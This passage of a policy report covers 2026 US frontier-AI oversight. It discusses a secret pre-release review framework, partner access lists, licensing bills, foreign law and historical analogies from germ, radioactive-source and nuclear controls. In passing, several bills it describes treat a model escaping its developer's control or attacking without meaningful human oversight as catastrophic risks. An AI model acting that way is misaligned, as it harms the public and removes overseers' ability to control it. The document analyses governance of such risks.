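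Within days CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would also put the White House in charge of deciding who could use new models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak. The report, which The Next Web summarises in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, relied on two people familiar with the matter. A White House official responded that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary.

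The published documents support the official on one point, since they assign Gold Eagle work on vulnerabilities and the June order deals with trusted partners in a different section. If CNBC's sources were right, the administration had enlarged the programme without announcing it. The two accounts are also more compatible than they appear, because a developer may be free to keep its list private and still decide that asking for approval is safer.

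According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the approved list had roughly 100 organisations and no published criteria by early August. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The lack of published criteria was in one respect worse for excluded companies than the rules Anthropic published in October, from which a rejected firm can tell what it lacks.

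By October the government's role also reached into routine vetting, through its joint review with Anthropic of applicants for the company's highest tier.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework on 1 August, within the 60 days. On 4 August they discussed it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, which agreed to take part. The administration decided not to publish the framework.

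Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from firsthand and secondhand accounts, which Nolan (2026) collects in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national-security risk, but one source said that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close as possible to the finished product. Officials from several agencies share the review.

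During that time the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's own employees have only limited use of it. If the reports are accurate, these restrictions go further than the June order, which deals with access by the government and partners. A company can misuse or lose control of a powerful model before releasing it, so limits on internal use address a gap. They may also slow the company's research while it waits.

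The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, although a check before release would matter most for them because no one can withdraw them later. Some of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese developers, who would have little reason to volunteer for a review anyway. Nolan reports that companies disagree about who gains from the omission. Developers of open-weight models avoid a review, but cautious customers may prefer a closed model that appears to have government approval.

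In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Two non-profits, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, led the letter. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers had mostly not taken part in the August talks. The coalition argued that secrecy strengthened the largest companies while everyone else had to guess at the rules.

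There are good reasons to keep part of such a framework secret. Publishing detailed tests could reveal to a hostile government which attacks US agencies fear most, and a developer might train a model to score just below the threshold. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but points out that export rules have long combined secrecy with published limits. For example, the government has told companies how long an encryption key can be before controls apply, without revealing how it assesses the products.

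### The White House Accord

On 29 September the president and a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. As the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, and an executive order of the same day directed federal agencies to use it.

The first firm dates came in December. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which will define what the auditors should check, are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

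These deadlines concern how developers run their own operations. An auditor might find that a company guards its weights badly or lets too many employees use an unreleased model. The summer's arrangements included no such independent check. The deadlines do not help an organisation find out why it is not on the trusted partner list.

### How well the arrangement worked

The government stopped the distribution of a model three days after its release, faster than any legislature could have acted. But the letter was crude compared with a developer's ability to suspend a single suspicious account. The Commerce Department sorted users by nationality and in practice cut off everyone. Organisations using Mythos 5 to repair critical software lost access for two weeks, as did Britain's AISI, which was in the middle of testing the models.

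The legality of the informal requests is harder to judge than that of the letter. Legion had a directive to challenge, but a request to OpenAI creates no legal duty, so a court has little to strike down. The June order also states that it gives nobody rights they can enforce against the government. Relying more on companies' cooperation made judges less likely to examine the administration's actions.

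De Mooy proposes five questions that a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer about a fair review. The June order answers them only in part:

| Question | What the order provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Those above a cyber threshold set by the NSA director | The threshold, which is classified |
| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days before release to partners | When the 30 days start, and what happens if officials want longer |
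| Who gets early access? | Partners chosen by the developer and the government together | The criteria |
| How can a developer challenge a decision? | Nothing | Whether it will get written reasons or an appeal |
| What will the public learn? | Nothing | Whether anyone will publish the number, length and results of reviews |

Under De Mooy's proposal, a model would go ahead automatically at the deadline unless officials named a legal power for holding it back and stated their reasons. The government could still hold back a model in an emergency, but it would have to justify doing so. Customers would benefit as well as developers. After the Fable shutdown, Spencer Fane advised companies to rewrite their contracts to specify who bears the cost if a government order suddenly removes a model.

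The evidence is mixed on whether the administration treated the companies fairly. It asked OpenAI to hold back a model of similar power within two weeks of its letter to Anthropic, which counts against the idea that it was only retaliating against Anthropic. Yet OpenAI got a request and kept control of its launch, while Anthropic got a legal order and lost a product it was already selling. Anthropic's refusal of an earlier request may explain the difference, but so may its bitter dispute with the Pentagon. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of open rules that apply equally to all.

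On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Kessler expected more rules on releasing frontier models, but told the committee he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

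## The case for licences set by law

In 2026 developers chose their partners by their own rules, and officials helped choose others from a list with no published criteria. Supporters of licensing object to both. If the law sets the conditions for a licence, applicants can read them before applying, the regulator must give reasons for a refusal, and applicants can appeal to someone who did not make the decision.

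Licences set by law would make favouritism harder to hide. A developer could not quietly prefer a good customer, and an official who punished a company for a quarrel with the president would have to give a reason that a judge could examine. De Mooy would limit the regulator to five decisions: approval, approval with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of set length to gather evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. If the regulator repeatedly failed to report on its work, its authority would expire unless Congress renewed it.

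In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, blames Congress for leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. He draws on that experience to argue that the law should bind every AI company, including those that would not accept rules voluntarily.

Developers have supported licensing too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once advocated licences for powerful models, before opinion moved towards rules that make developers publish their own safety plans. OpenAI's milder June 2026 proposal would make developers submit models for government evaluation before release. But Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the evaluator could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline.

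### What a licence could cover

A law could require permission for at least four activities, and each would stop different people:

| Licensed activity | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Large projects, before the capability exists | Small projects that produce dangerous models; skills a developer adds later |
| Holding the weights | Developers, cloud hosts and contractors with poor security | Customers who misuse an account; people with copies of published weights |
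| Releasing a model | Products with weak safeguards; open weights, before anyone can download them | Theft or misuse inside the company before release |
| Using offensive functions | Unqualified testers; customers who move to another developer after a ban | The developer's own use; members of the public who get past the safeguards |

A training licence comes earliest, before anyone knows exactly what the model will be able to do. Lawmakers have therefore often used computing power as a stand-in for ability. De Mooy notes that computing power is measurable, knowable in advance and tied to expensive hardware. But better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computing, and a little extra training can add a skill without pushing the model over the legal threshold. She would use computing power only to decide which models to examine more closely.

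A licence required only for release leaves the longest gap in the rules on custody, because a developer can use a model internally for months before selling it, and a thief can copy the weights in that time. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses.

Licensing users would do the most to reduce the unfairness of the trusted partner list. A small security firm could prove its competence once, to a regulator, instead of persuading each developer separately. Public summaries of the proposals before Congress do not describe a licence of this kind. The bills deal with developers and their models, so developers could still choose who gets the less restricted versions.

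### The proposals before Congress

None of the proposals was law in early December 2026. Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, and three House members released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act within weeks of that date. Representative Lori Trahan had also revised her FRONTIER Act, which she first wrote with Jay Obernolte, a Republican.

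*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these three. The fourth column below is the draft Anthropic privately showed lawmakers in the autumn.

| Clause | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | One Democrat | One Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican | None known |
| Condition for release | Government approval | No binding federal safety standard | Federal safety standards | No approval |
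| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain | Federal law overrides some |

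The MONITOR Act and Anthropic's draft differ most in practice when the government does nothing. Under the Act, a model without approval stays off the market, so delay hurts the developer. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer can release the model unless officials first win in court.

#### MONITOR and SAFE

Only the MONITOR Act creates a full licensing system for models. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. A statute would at least give a rejected developer something to challenge, which OpenAI lacked when officials asked it to hold back GPT-5.6.

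The SAFE AI Act would regulate more of what happens inside companies. Government evaluators would test models before developers used them internally as well as before release, which would close much of the gap left by a licence required only for release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

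The sponsors also promise limits on the government. The outline that accompanies *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) combines strong oversight with due process and limits the emergency power to models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months.

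#### FRONTIER

The July 2026 version of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) licenses evaluators instead of models. An organisation that wants to assess developers must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it found the fault and the developer ignored its advice.

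The July text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident could be a cyberattack the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or it could result from the model's help with a biological or cyber weapon. The definition excludes information already publicly available in similar form. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, so a spy agency's authorised hacking would fall outside it.

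Several provisions concern custody. Large developers would have to publish their plans for securing model weights, and the law would count theft of weights as a critical safety incident even if no harm followed. Releasing the weights of an existing model would count as a substantial modification, which requires a new risk assessment.

The threshold for coverage is less well designed. The text covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training. The regulator may raise that figure but not lower it. Raising it makes sense if ordinary models come to need that much computing. But dangerous models may come to need less, and then only Congress could bring them back under the law.

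#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft offers the most protection against arbitrary decisions. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it.

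The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal district judge in Washington. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) notes that the draft forbids any other department or official to suspend a model. If the draft had been law in June, it would probably have ruled out the letter that took Fable 5 offline. The Commerce Department would have had to show that a few minor, already known flaws pointed to an imminent catastrophe.

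The same test could also protect a dangerous model. An exploit-writing model may do no harm until some unknown customer misuses it, and by the time that risk is imminent, the court may have only hours to act. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

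The draft is also weak on evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits, since nobody licenses them. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the clause on state laws.

A law can let officials act immediately to protect the public and still give the company a hearing afterwards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make an order to a licence holder effective immediately when public safety requires it, and the holder can then demand a hearing. An AI law on this model could let officials halt a release for a short, fixed period while a judge reviewed the evidence.

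All four proposals also put the Commerce Department in charge, which is hard to reconcile with the demand for an independent regulator. In the FRONTIER Act's July text, the commerce secretary appoints the official who writes the rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is more independent of the White House because its five members serve fixed terms and no more than three can come from one party, although President Trump dismissed a commissioner in 2025.

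### European and Chinese law

The European Union's AI Act, already in force, regulates the strongest models without requiring approval for each release. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American bill's figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights and the computers that hold them.

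The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer can argue that its model should not be classified this way and can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts. Foreign companies that offer models in Europe have the same duties, and publishing the weights does not exempt a model with systemic risk.

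The Act mainly regulates developers. It does not create a licence for security testers who want an offensive version, and it excludes systems that governments use only for military or national security purposes.

Since 2023, China has required something closer to permission. Companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public in China generative AI services that could influence public opinion. These rules developed largely out of controls on online content.

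In October 2026 China proposed a second kind of control, on exports. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). A company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use one through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026).

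The Chinese draft therefore controls where a model runs much more than who uses it. The US Commerce Department did nearly the reverse in June, when it treated use by any foreigner as an export. China's approach disrupts customers less and is better suited to keeping technology in the country, but it would not stop a foreign attacker from opening an account with a Chinese provider.

### Licences for dangerous germs

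The US Federal Select Agent Program licenses custody of organisms and toxins that could cause mass harm, such as anthrax and the Ebola virus. It began after Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post in 1995 using the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. Congress responded in 1996 with controls on transfers of listed agents. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, it extended the controls to possession.

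A laboratory must now register with the health or agriculture department, say which agents it will hold and what work it will do, and name an official responsible for compliance. About 230 organisations were registered in the early 2020s. Registration lasts up to three years, and inspectors visit to check the building, security plan and records.

Each person with access also needs approval, which depends on an FBI check of criminal, immigration and terrorism records. Some people cannot qualify, including anyone convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. For the most dangerous agents, laboratories must also assess staff before granting access and continue to monitor them afterwards.

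Laboratories keep inventories of stored agents, get approval before sending any to another laboratory, and report a theft or loss immediately. A laboratory that loses its registration has 30 days to appeal, and an individual who fails the check has 180 days. The department that runs the programme hears the appeal, so the review has little independence.

This programme is the closest working model for licensing custody of weights, because germs can multiply much as weights can be copied. Someone who takes a few cells from a freezer and grows more may not change the number of vials an inspector counts, so the programme has to control people and laboratories as well as stocks. A similar law for AI would require registration of each site that held the weights, a list of everyone who could copy them, and approval before a developer sent a copy to a contractor or a cloud host.

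The programme has also failed. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an Army laboratory scientist who was authorised to handle anthrax. He died before any trial. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an Army site in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for about 12 years, believing it was dead. Nearly 200 laboratories received some. The rules did not cover dead samples, so they were not applied to these live ones either. An AI law that exempted models below some level of danger would similarly depend on accurate tests.

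In 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, criticised the programme for not being fully independent, because the two departments that ran it also had laboratories that it supervised. The Commerce Department would be in a similar position if it ran powerful models while licensing other holders.

### Undercover tests of radioactive source licences

Hospitals, builders and oil companies use sealed radioactive sources, which a terrorist could pack around explosives to make a "dirty bomb". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or a state that has an agreement with it, licenses their use. International guidelines sort the sources into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous.

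GAO investigators tested the system in 2007 by inventing two companies. The commission sent one a licence within 28 days without visiting it. The licence limited how much the company could buy, so the investigators altered a copy to remove the limit. Two suppliers then agreed to sell them 45 gauges that builders use to measure moisture in soil, which together held enough material to reach category 3. The other company applied to Maryland, but the investigators withdrew the application after officials said they would inspect the company's office and that approval would take at least seven months.

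The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its procedures, and regulators began visiting unfamiliar applicants. In 2016 GAO reported on a harder test, in which its investigators invented three companies and rented premises for inspectors to see. Two of the companies failed to get a licence, but the third got one after an official visited its empty site and accepted its promise to install security later. Using that licence and an altered copy, the investigators got two sellers to agree to supply category 3 quantities of radioactive material, which together amounted to the more dangerous category 2.

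| | 2007 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented companies | 2 | 3 |
| Licences obtained | 1 | 1 |
| Material sellers agreed to supply | 45 gauges, together category 3 | Two category 3 quantities, together category 2 |

The site visits helped, since Maryland's plan to make one ended the first attempt there. But the tests also exposed failures after licensing, when sellers accepted forged licences and no one added up the separate orders. The national database that tracked sources covered only categories 1 and 2, and sellers of category 3 material did not have to check a buyer's licence with the regulator. In 2022 GAO reported that its investigators had again used forged licences, this time to buy category 3 material from two vendors. The investigators refused the shipments on delivery.

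An AI regulator could prevent forgery more easily, because a developer can check a licence electronically every time a customer logs in and cut off access within minutes if the regulator revokes it. Tracking a customer's total use across companies would be harder. A customer could divide an attack between OpenAI and Anthropic so that neither saw enough to be suspicious, and the regulator would catch this only if the companies shared information about licensed users. Outsiders measured the failures in the undercover tests and published them, which rarely happens with private vetting. Any screening system can make errors, but Congress could require regular undercover tests of an AI licence from the start.

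### Objections

Licensing is slow. The July FRONTIER text gives the regulator 180 days to write its main rules and developers a year to publish compliant safety plans. Some terms could take longer to define. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had still not settled which incidents it covered. There is also no accepted way to measure some of the risks, such as a model escaping control.

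Supporters of independent evaluators think these evaluators can keep up with AI better than a statute can. According to Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI governance group, wants evaluators to compete in a market and be held accountable for real-world outcomes. This might work if the regulator could revoke the evaluators' licences, but without that power Bullock's worry about cheap audits applies. Khan suggests that the government could do the evaluations itself, since there are only about five frontier laboratories.

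Some of the delay also has a purpose. When an agency must publish a draft rule, take comments and explain its decision, companies can plan and outsiders can object to a rule that suits one developer. Khan warns that a body free to revise its standards quickly is also open to constant influence from the companies that know most. The best reply to the charge of slowness is therefore to create a narrow emergency power early, as in the SAFE AI Act draft, and write the fuller rules at the pace public consultation needs.

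A second objection is that licences favour large firms, which can afford the lawyers and audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act set a penalty of $1 million per violation, and that the trade group NetChoice feared the bill's audits would expose trade secrets. The July text partly addresses this objection by exempting smaller companies. Its transparency duties apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must be assessed by a licensed evaluator.

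These limits protect start-ups, but they are based on the size of the company rather than the danger of its model. A small, well-funded laboratory could build a strong hacking model and escape the closest scrutiny. Khan adds that a growing company would still face the full cost when it tried to join the leading companies.

The burden could be worse for users than for developers, because a hospital or university has less money. Dias and colleagues (2010), who studied US research on anthrax and Ebola, estimated that the cost per published paper rose two- to fivefold after the security laws that followed the 2001 attacks. A user's licence for AI would need cheap lower tiers, or the least protected defenders would give up on getting one.

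The hardest objection is that a licensing law has limited reach over foreign and open-weight models. Congress can punish an American company that releases a model without permission and forbid American cloud companies to host an unlicensed one, but it can't make a Chinese developer apply for a licence, nor can it retrieve a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The European approach reaches foreign companies that want European customers, but a developer that gives its weights away may not need customers.

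Licensing can still stop an American developer from publishing dangerous weights, and it can require the companies with the strongest models to meet a security standard that makes theft less likely. Both benefits shrink as freely available models improve. A licence for offensive functions would then burden honest testers, while attackers used models that require no licence. Any licensing law would therefore need a way to drop controls on abilities that had become common. The July FRONTIER text partly does this by excluding information that people can already get elsewhere.

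## The case for international oversight or shared custody

One country's licensing law binds only the companies within its reach, but people everywhere use the software that an AI system with offensive capabilities can attack. A bank in Nairobi, a hospital in Lyon and a power company in Texas may all run the same version of Linux, so a flaw that a model finds in it affects all three. If a government keeps that flaw secret for its own spies to use instead of telling the maintainers, other countries stay exposed without knowing it.

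A state's monopoly also alarms its rivals, who can't tell whether it is repairing its own networks or preparing to attack theirs. Reports that the NSA used Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks give Beijing reason to assume the US is preparing an attack, speed up its own AI work and try to steal the weights. Inspection would give each side some evidence of what the other was doing.

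Countries without a dangerous offensive AI system depend on those that have one. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said two countries and a few companies hold most of the capacity to turn AI into a weapon. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said small states often have no say in the rules that affect them. Attackers can still reach hospitals and banks in those states.

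People who call for international control may mean any of three things:

- **Shared custody:** an international body holds the weights, runs the systems and decides who may use them.
- **Inspection:** companies and governments keep their own systems, and international inspectors check that they follow agreed rules.
- **Access agreements:** countries with the strongest models promise to let others use them, on terms known in advance.

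A leading state would give up the most under shared custody, because the capability would no longer belong to it alone. Under inspection it would lose some secrecy, and under an access agreement it would mainly lose the freedom to cut off friendly states' access.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed shared custody of nuclear technology in 1946, when it alone had the atomic bomb. The idea came from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, whose advisers included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. They thought inspection alone would fail. The same plant could make fuel for electricity or material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess its owner's intentions.

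The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear facilities, including uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors that made plutonium. Countries could still do safer work, such as using radioactive isotopes in hospitals. A government that ran its own enrichment plant would break the rules, whatever the plant's purpose. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that a government that seized the plants on its own territory would not gain a large lead.

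Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised plan to the UN on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its stock, but only after the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. Each order protected the side that proposed it. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm in return for little more than a promise.

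The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto in an organisation where the United States had more allies. It was already working on its own bomb, and the plan would have stopped that work. In December a UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council could not adopt it against Soviet opposition. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

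The problem Acheson's advisers identified also arises with AI, since a state can describe almost any work on an offensive model as defensive. But countries would find it even harder to agree on the order of steps, because a country that hands over a model's weights, unlike one that hands over a bomb, could secretly keep a copy. An international custodian could therefore have the model without knowing who else had it.

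### How nuclear inspectors account for material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants but leaves them under national control. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The agency tries to detect the loss of enough material for a bomb before anyone could build one. It treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as enough.

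Each site keeps accounts, which inspectors check by weighing and sampling. They calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a storage site opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg. It should end with 105 kg. If inspectors find 104.6 kg, 0.4 kg is unaccounted for, and they have to decide whether measurement error could explain it. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a container or moved material.

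Accounting for plutonium gets harder as a plant gets bigger. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten times the amount the agency counts as enough for a bomb. Inspectors of large plants therefore rely heavily on cameras, seals and frequent checks as well as the annual balance.

The accounts also cover only what a country declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear programme. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more sites and lets them take swabs for traces of undeclared work. Countries have to agree to it separately.

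Inspectors also cannot stop a government from leaving a treaty. North Korea expelled them in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty also exempts the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France from full inspection, although each has volunteered some sites. A similar exemption for the leading AI powers would limit full inspection to countries with weaker systems.

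### The two smallpox repositories

In the mid-1970s about 75 laboratories held smallpox virus. As the World Health Organization (WHO) finished eradicating the disease, it persuaded laboratories to destroy or transfer their samples. By 1984 only two approved collections remained, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the other in Moscow. In 1994 the Russian collection moved to Vector, a research centre in Siberia.

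The United States and Russia each guard their own collection of smallpox virus. WHO teams visit about every two years to examine the buildings, safety procedures and security, and a WHO committee reviews proposed research with live virus. The repositories keep registers of their vials, but counting vials has the same weakness as in the US programme for dangerous germs. The inspectors therefore mainly check that the virus is securely contained.

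International oversight of the two official smallpox collections can't show that nobody else has the virus. In 2014 staff found six forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storage room near Washington, and two contained live virus. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who left for the United States in 1992, revealed a worse failure. He said the Soviet Union had made smallpox into a weapon on a large scale while the world trusted it to keep one of the two collections.

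Governments have argued for decades about whether to destroy the remaining stocks of smallpox virus. In 1996 WHO's member states set a deadline of June 1999, but they postponed it in 1999 and again in 2002, and more than twenty years later they had not agreed on a new date. Those who want to keep the virus say scientists need it to test drugs and vaccines. Their opponents think an escape would do more harm than the research could justify.

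Canadian scientists complicated the argument by building horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. If someone could do the same with smallpox, neither destroying both collections nor confining them to two buildings would eliminate the danger. Independent development has already created the same problem for AI custody. Smallpox samples also had little commercial value by the time laboratories gave them up, unlike a model that writes software for paying customers.

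### What could be counted for AI

Because a thief can copy weights without removing anything, an inspector of AI would have to count the equipment and activity around them:

| What to count | How to check it | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI chips | Compare manufacturers' sales records with serial numbers in data centres | Smuggled chips |
| Data centres | Look for large power supplies and cooling systems, by satellite and on site | Small sites, and the purpose of the work inside |
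| Training logs | Repeat a sample of the recorded steps and compare the results | Training on undeclared chips |
| Usage logs | Check who used the offensive versions, and for what | Use of a stolen or hidden copy |

Training a large model from scratch is the easiest activity to detect. The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can sustain roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so a single chip would need almost 8,000 years to reach that threshold, and a developer would need about 29,000 chips to reach it in 100 days. Newer chips reduce the number, but the project would still need a large building and many megawatts of power.

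An inspector also needs to know what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they were training. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights, and it changes if even one weight changes. The developer would keep a full record of its training, and inspectors could rerun parts of the training to check whether the fingerprints matched.

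This could catch a developer that trained a banned model and reported a harmless one. It would be much less effective against copying, because a finished model can run on a single rack of chips. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's hardest range used far too little computing power to show up in a national count of chips. A registered fingerprint can confirm which model a server is running, but it can't show that no other copy exists.

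AI inspection would therefore work best as a warning that someone was building a new system, giving other countries time to respond. Counting chips could also verify a limit on the size of training runs, as long as better algorithms didn't let developers reach the same ability with far less computing.

### What other countries were offered in 2026

Other countries' access has so far depended mainly on the developers' choices. Axios reported that in April OpenAI began briefing members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, so that they could be vetted for access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI later expanded its partnerships to organisations in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the EU, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*.

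Anthropic's June expansion of Glasswing took Mythos Preview to more than 15 countries. Anthropic wrote that the first partners had by then found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Many more countries may have benefited indirectly, because many of those flaws were presumably in products sold worldwide. But a country outside the programme could not use the model on software that only its own tax office or hospitals ran.

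Ten days after that expansion, the US issued its directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which treated citizens of allied and hostile states alike. US companies and federal agencies were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. While the directive was still in force, OpenAI announced its wider foreign partnerships and, on the same day, released a version of GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on the CyberGym test. Foreign access therefore depended on which company a country had dealt with as well as on how dangerous the models were.

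Mayur Upadhyaya, who runs the software company APIContext, points out in SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* that development teams and suppliers are international, so a rule based on nationality is hard to apply without disrupting legitimate work. He advises companies to plan for losing access to a model as they would for losing a cloud provider.

Access to Mythos was a major topic at the G7 summit in Evian that month, although RUSI reports that the leaders did not discuss the directive itself. RUSI expects such cut-offs to strengthen demand for "AI sovereignty", meaning national control over the models a country relies on. The European Commission had just announced a package that included European AI tools and infrastructure. A British group including the defence companies BAE Systems and Babcock planned a sovereign frontier model.

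Poorer countries are more likely to turn to open-weight models. RUSI's example of a country using one is Singapore, whose national programme builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. These models are cheap and no foreign government can switch them off, but nobody can monitor dangerous users or suspend their access. If the United States cuts off allies to slow the spread of the capability, it may speed the adoption of systems that no one controls. A published access agreement would reduce allies' incentive to adopt open-weight models by setting out when a supplier could withdraw a model and how much notice they would get.

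The EU's AI Office has the legal power to require developers to let it evaluate their general-purpose models, a form of access that most countries lack. This helps a regulator judge a model's dangers, but it doesn't give a European hospital a model it can use to check its own systems.

### The Pall Mall Process

Governments have some experience agreeing on rules for commercial hacking tools. Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to limit the misuse of spyware and similar products, which can let a customer break into a phone without its owner noticing. A code of practice for governments followed in April 2025, and 27 countries have signed it.

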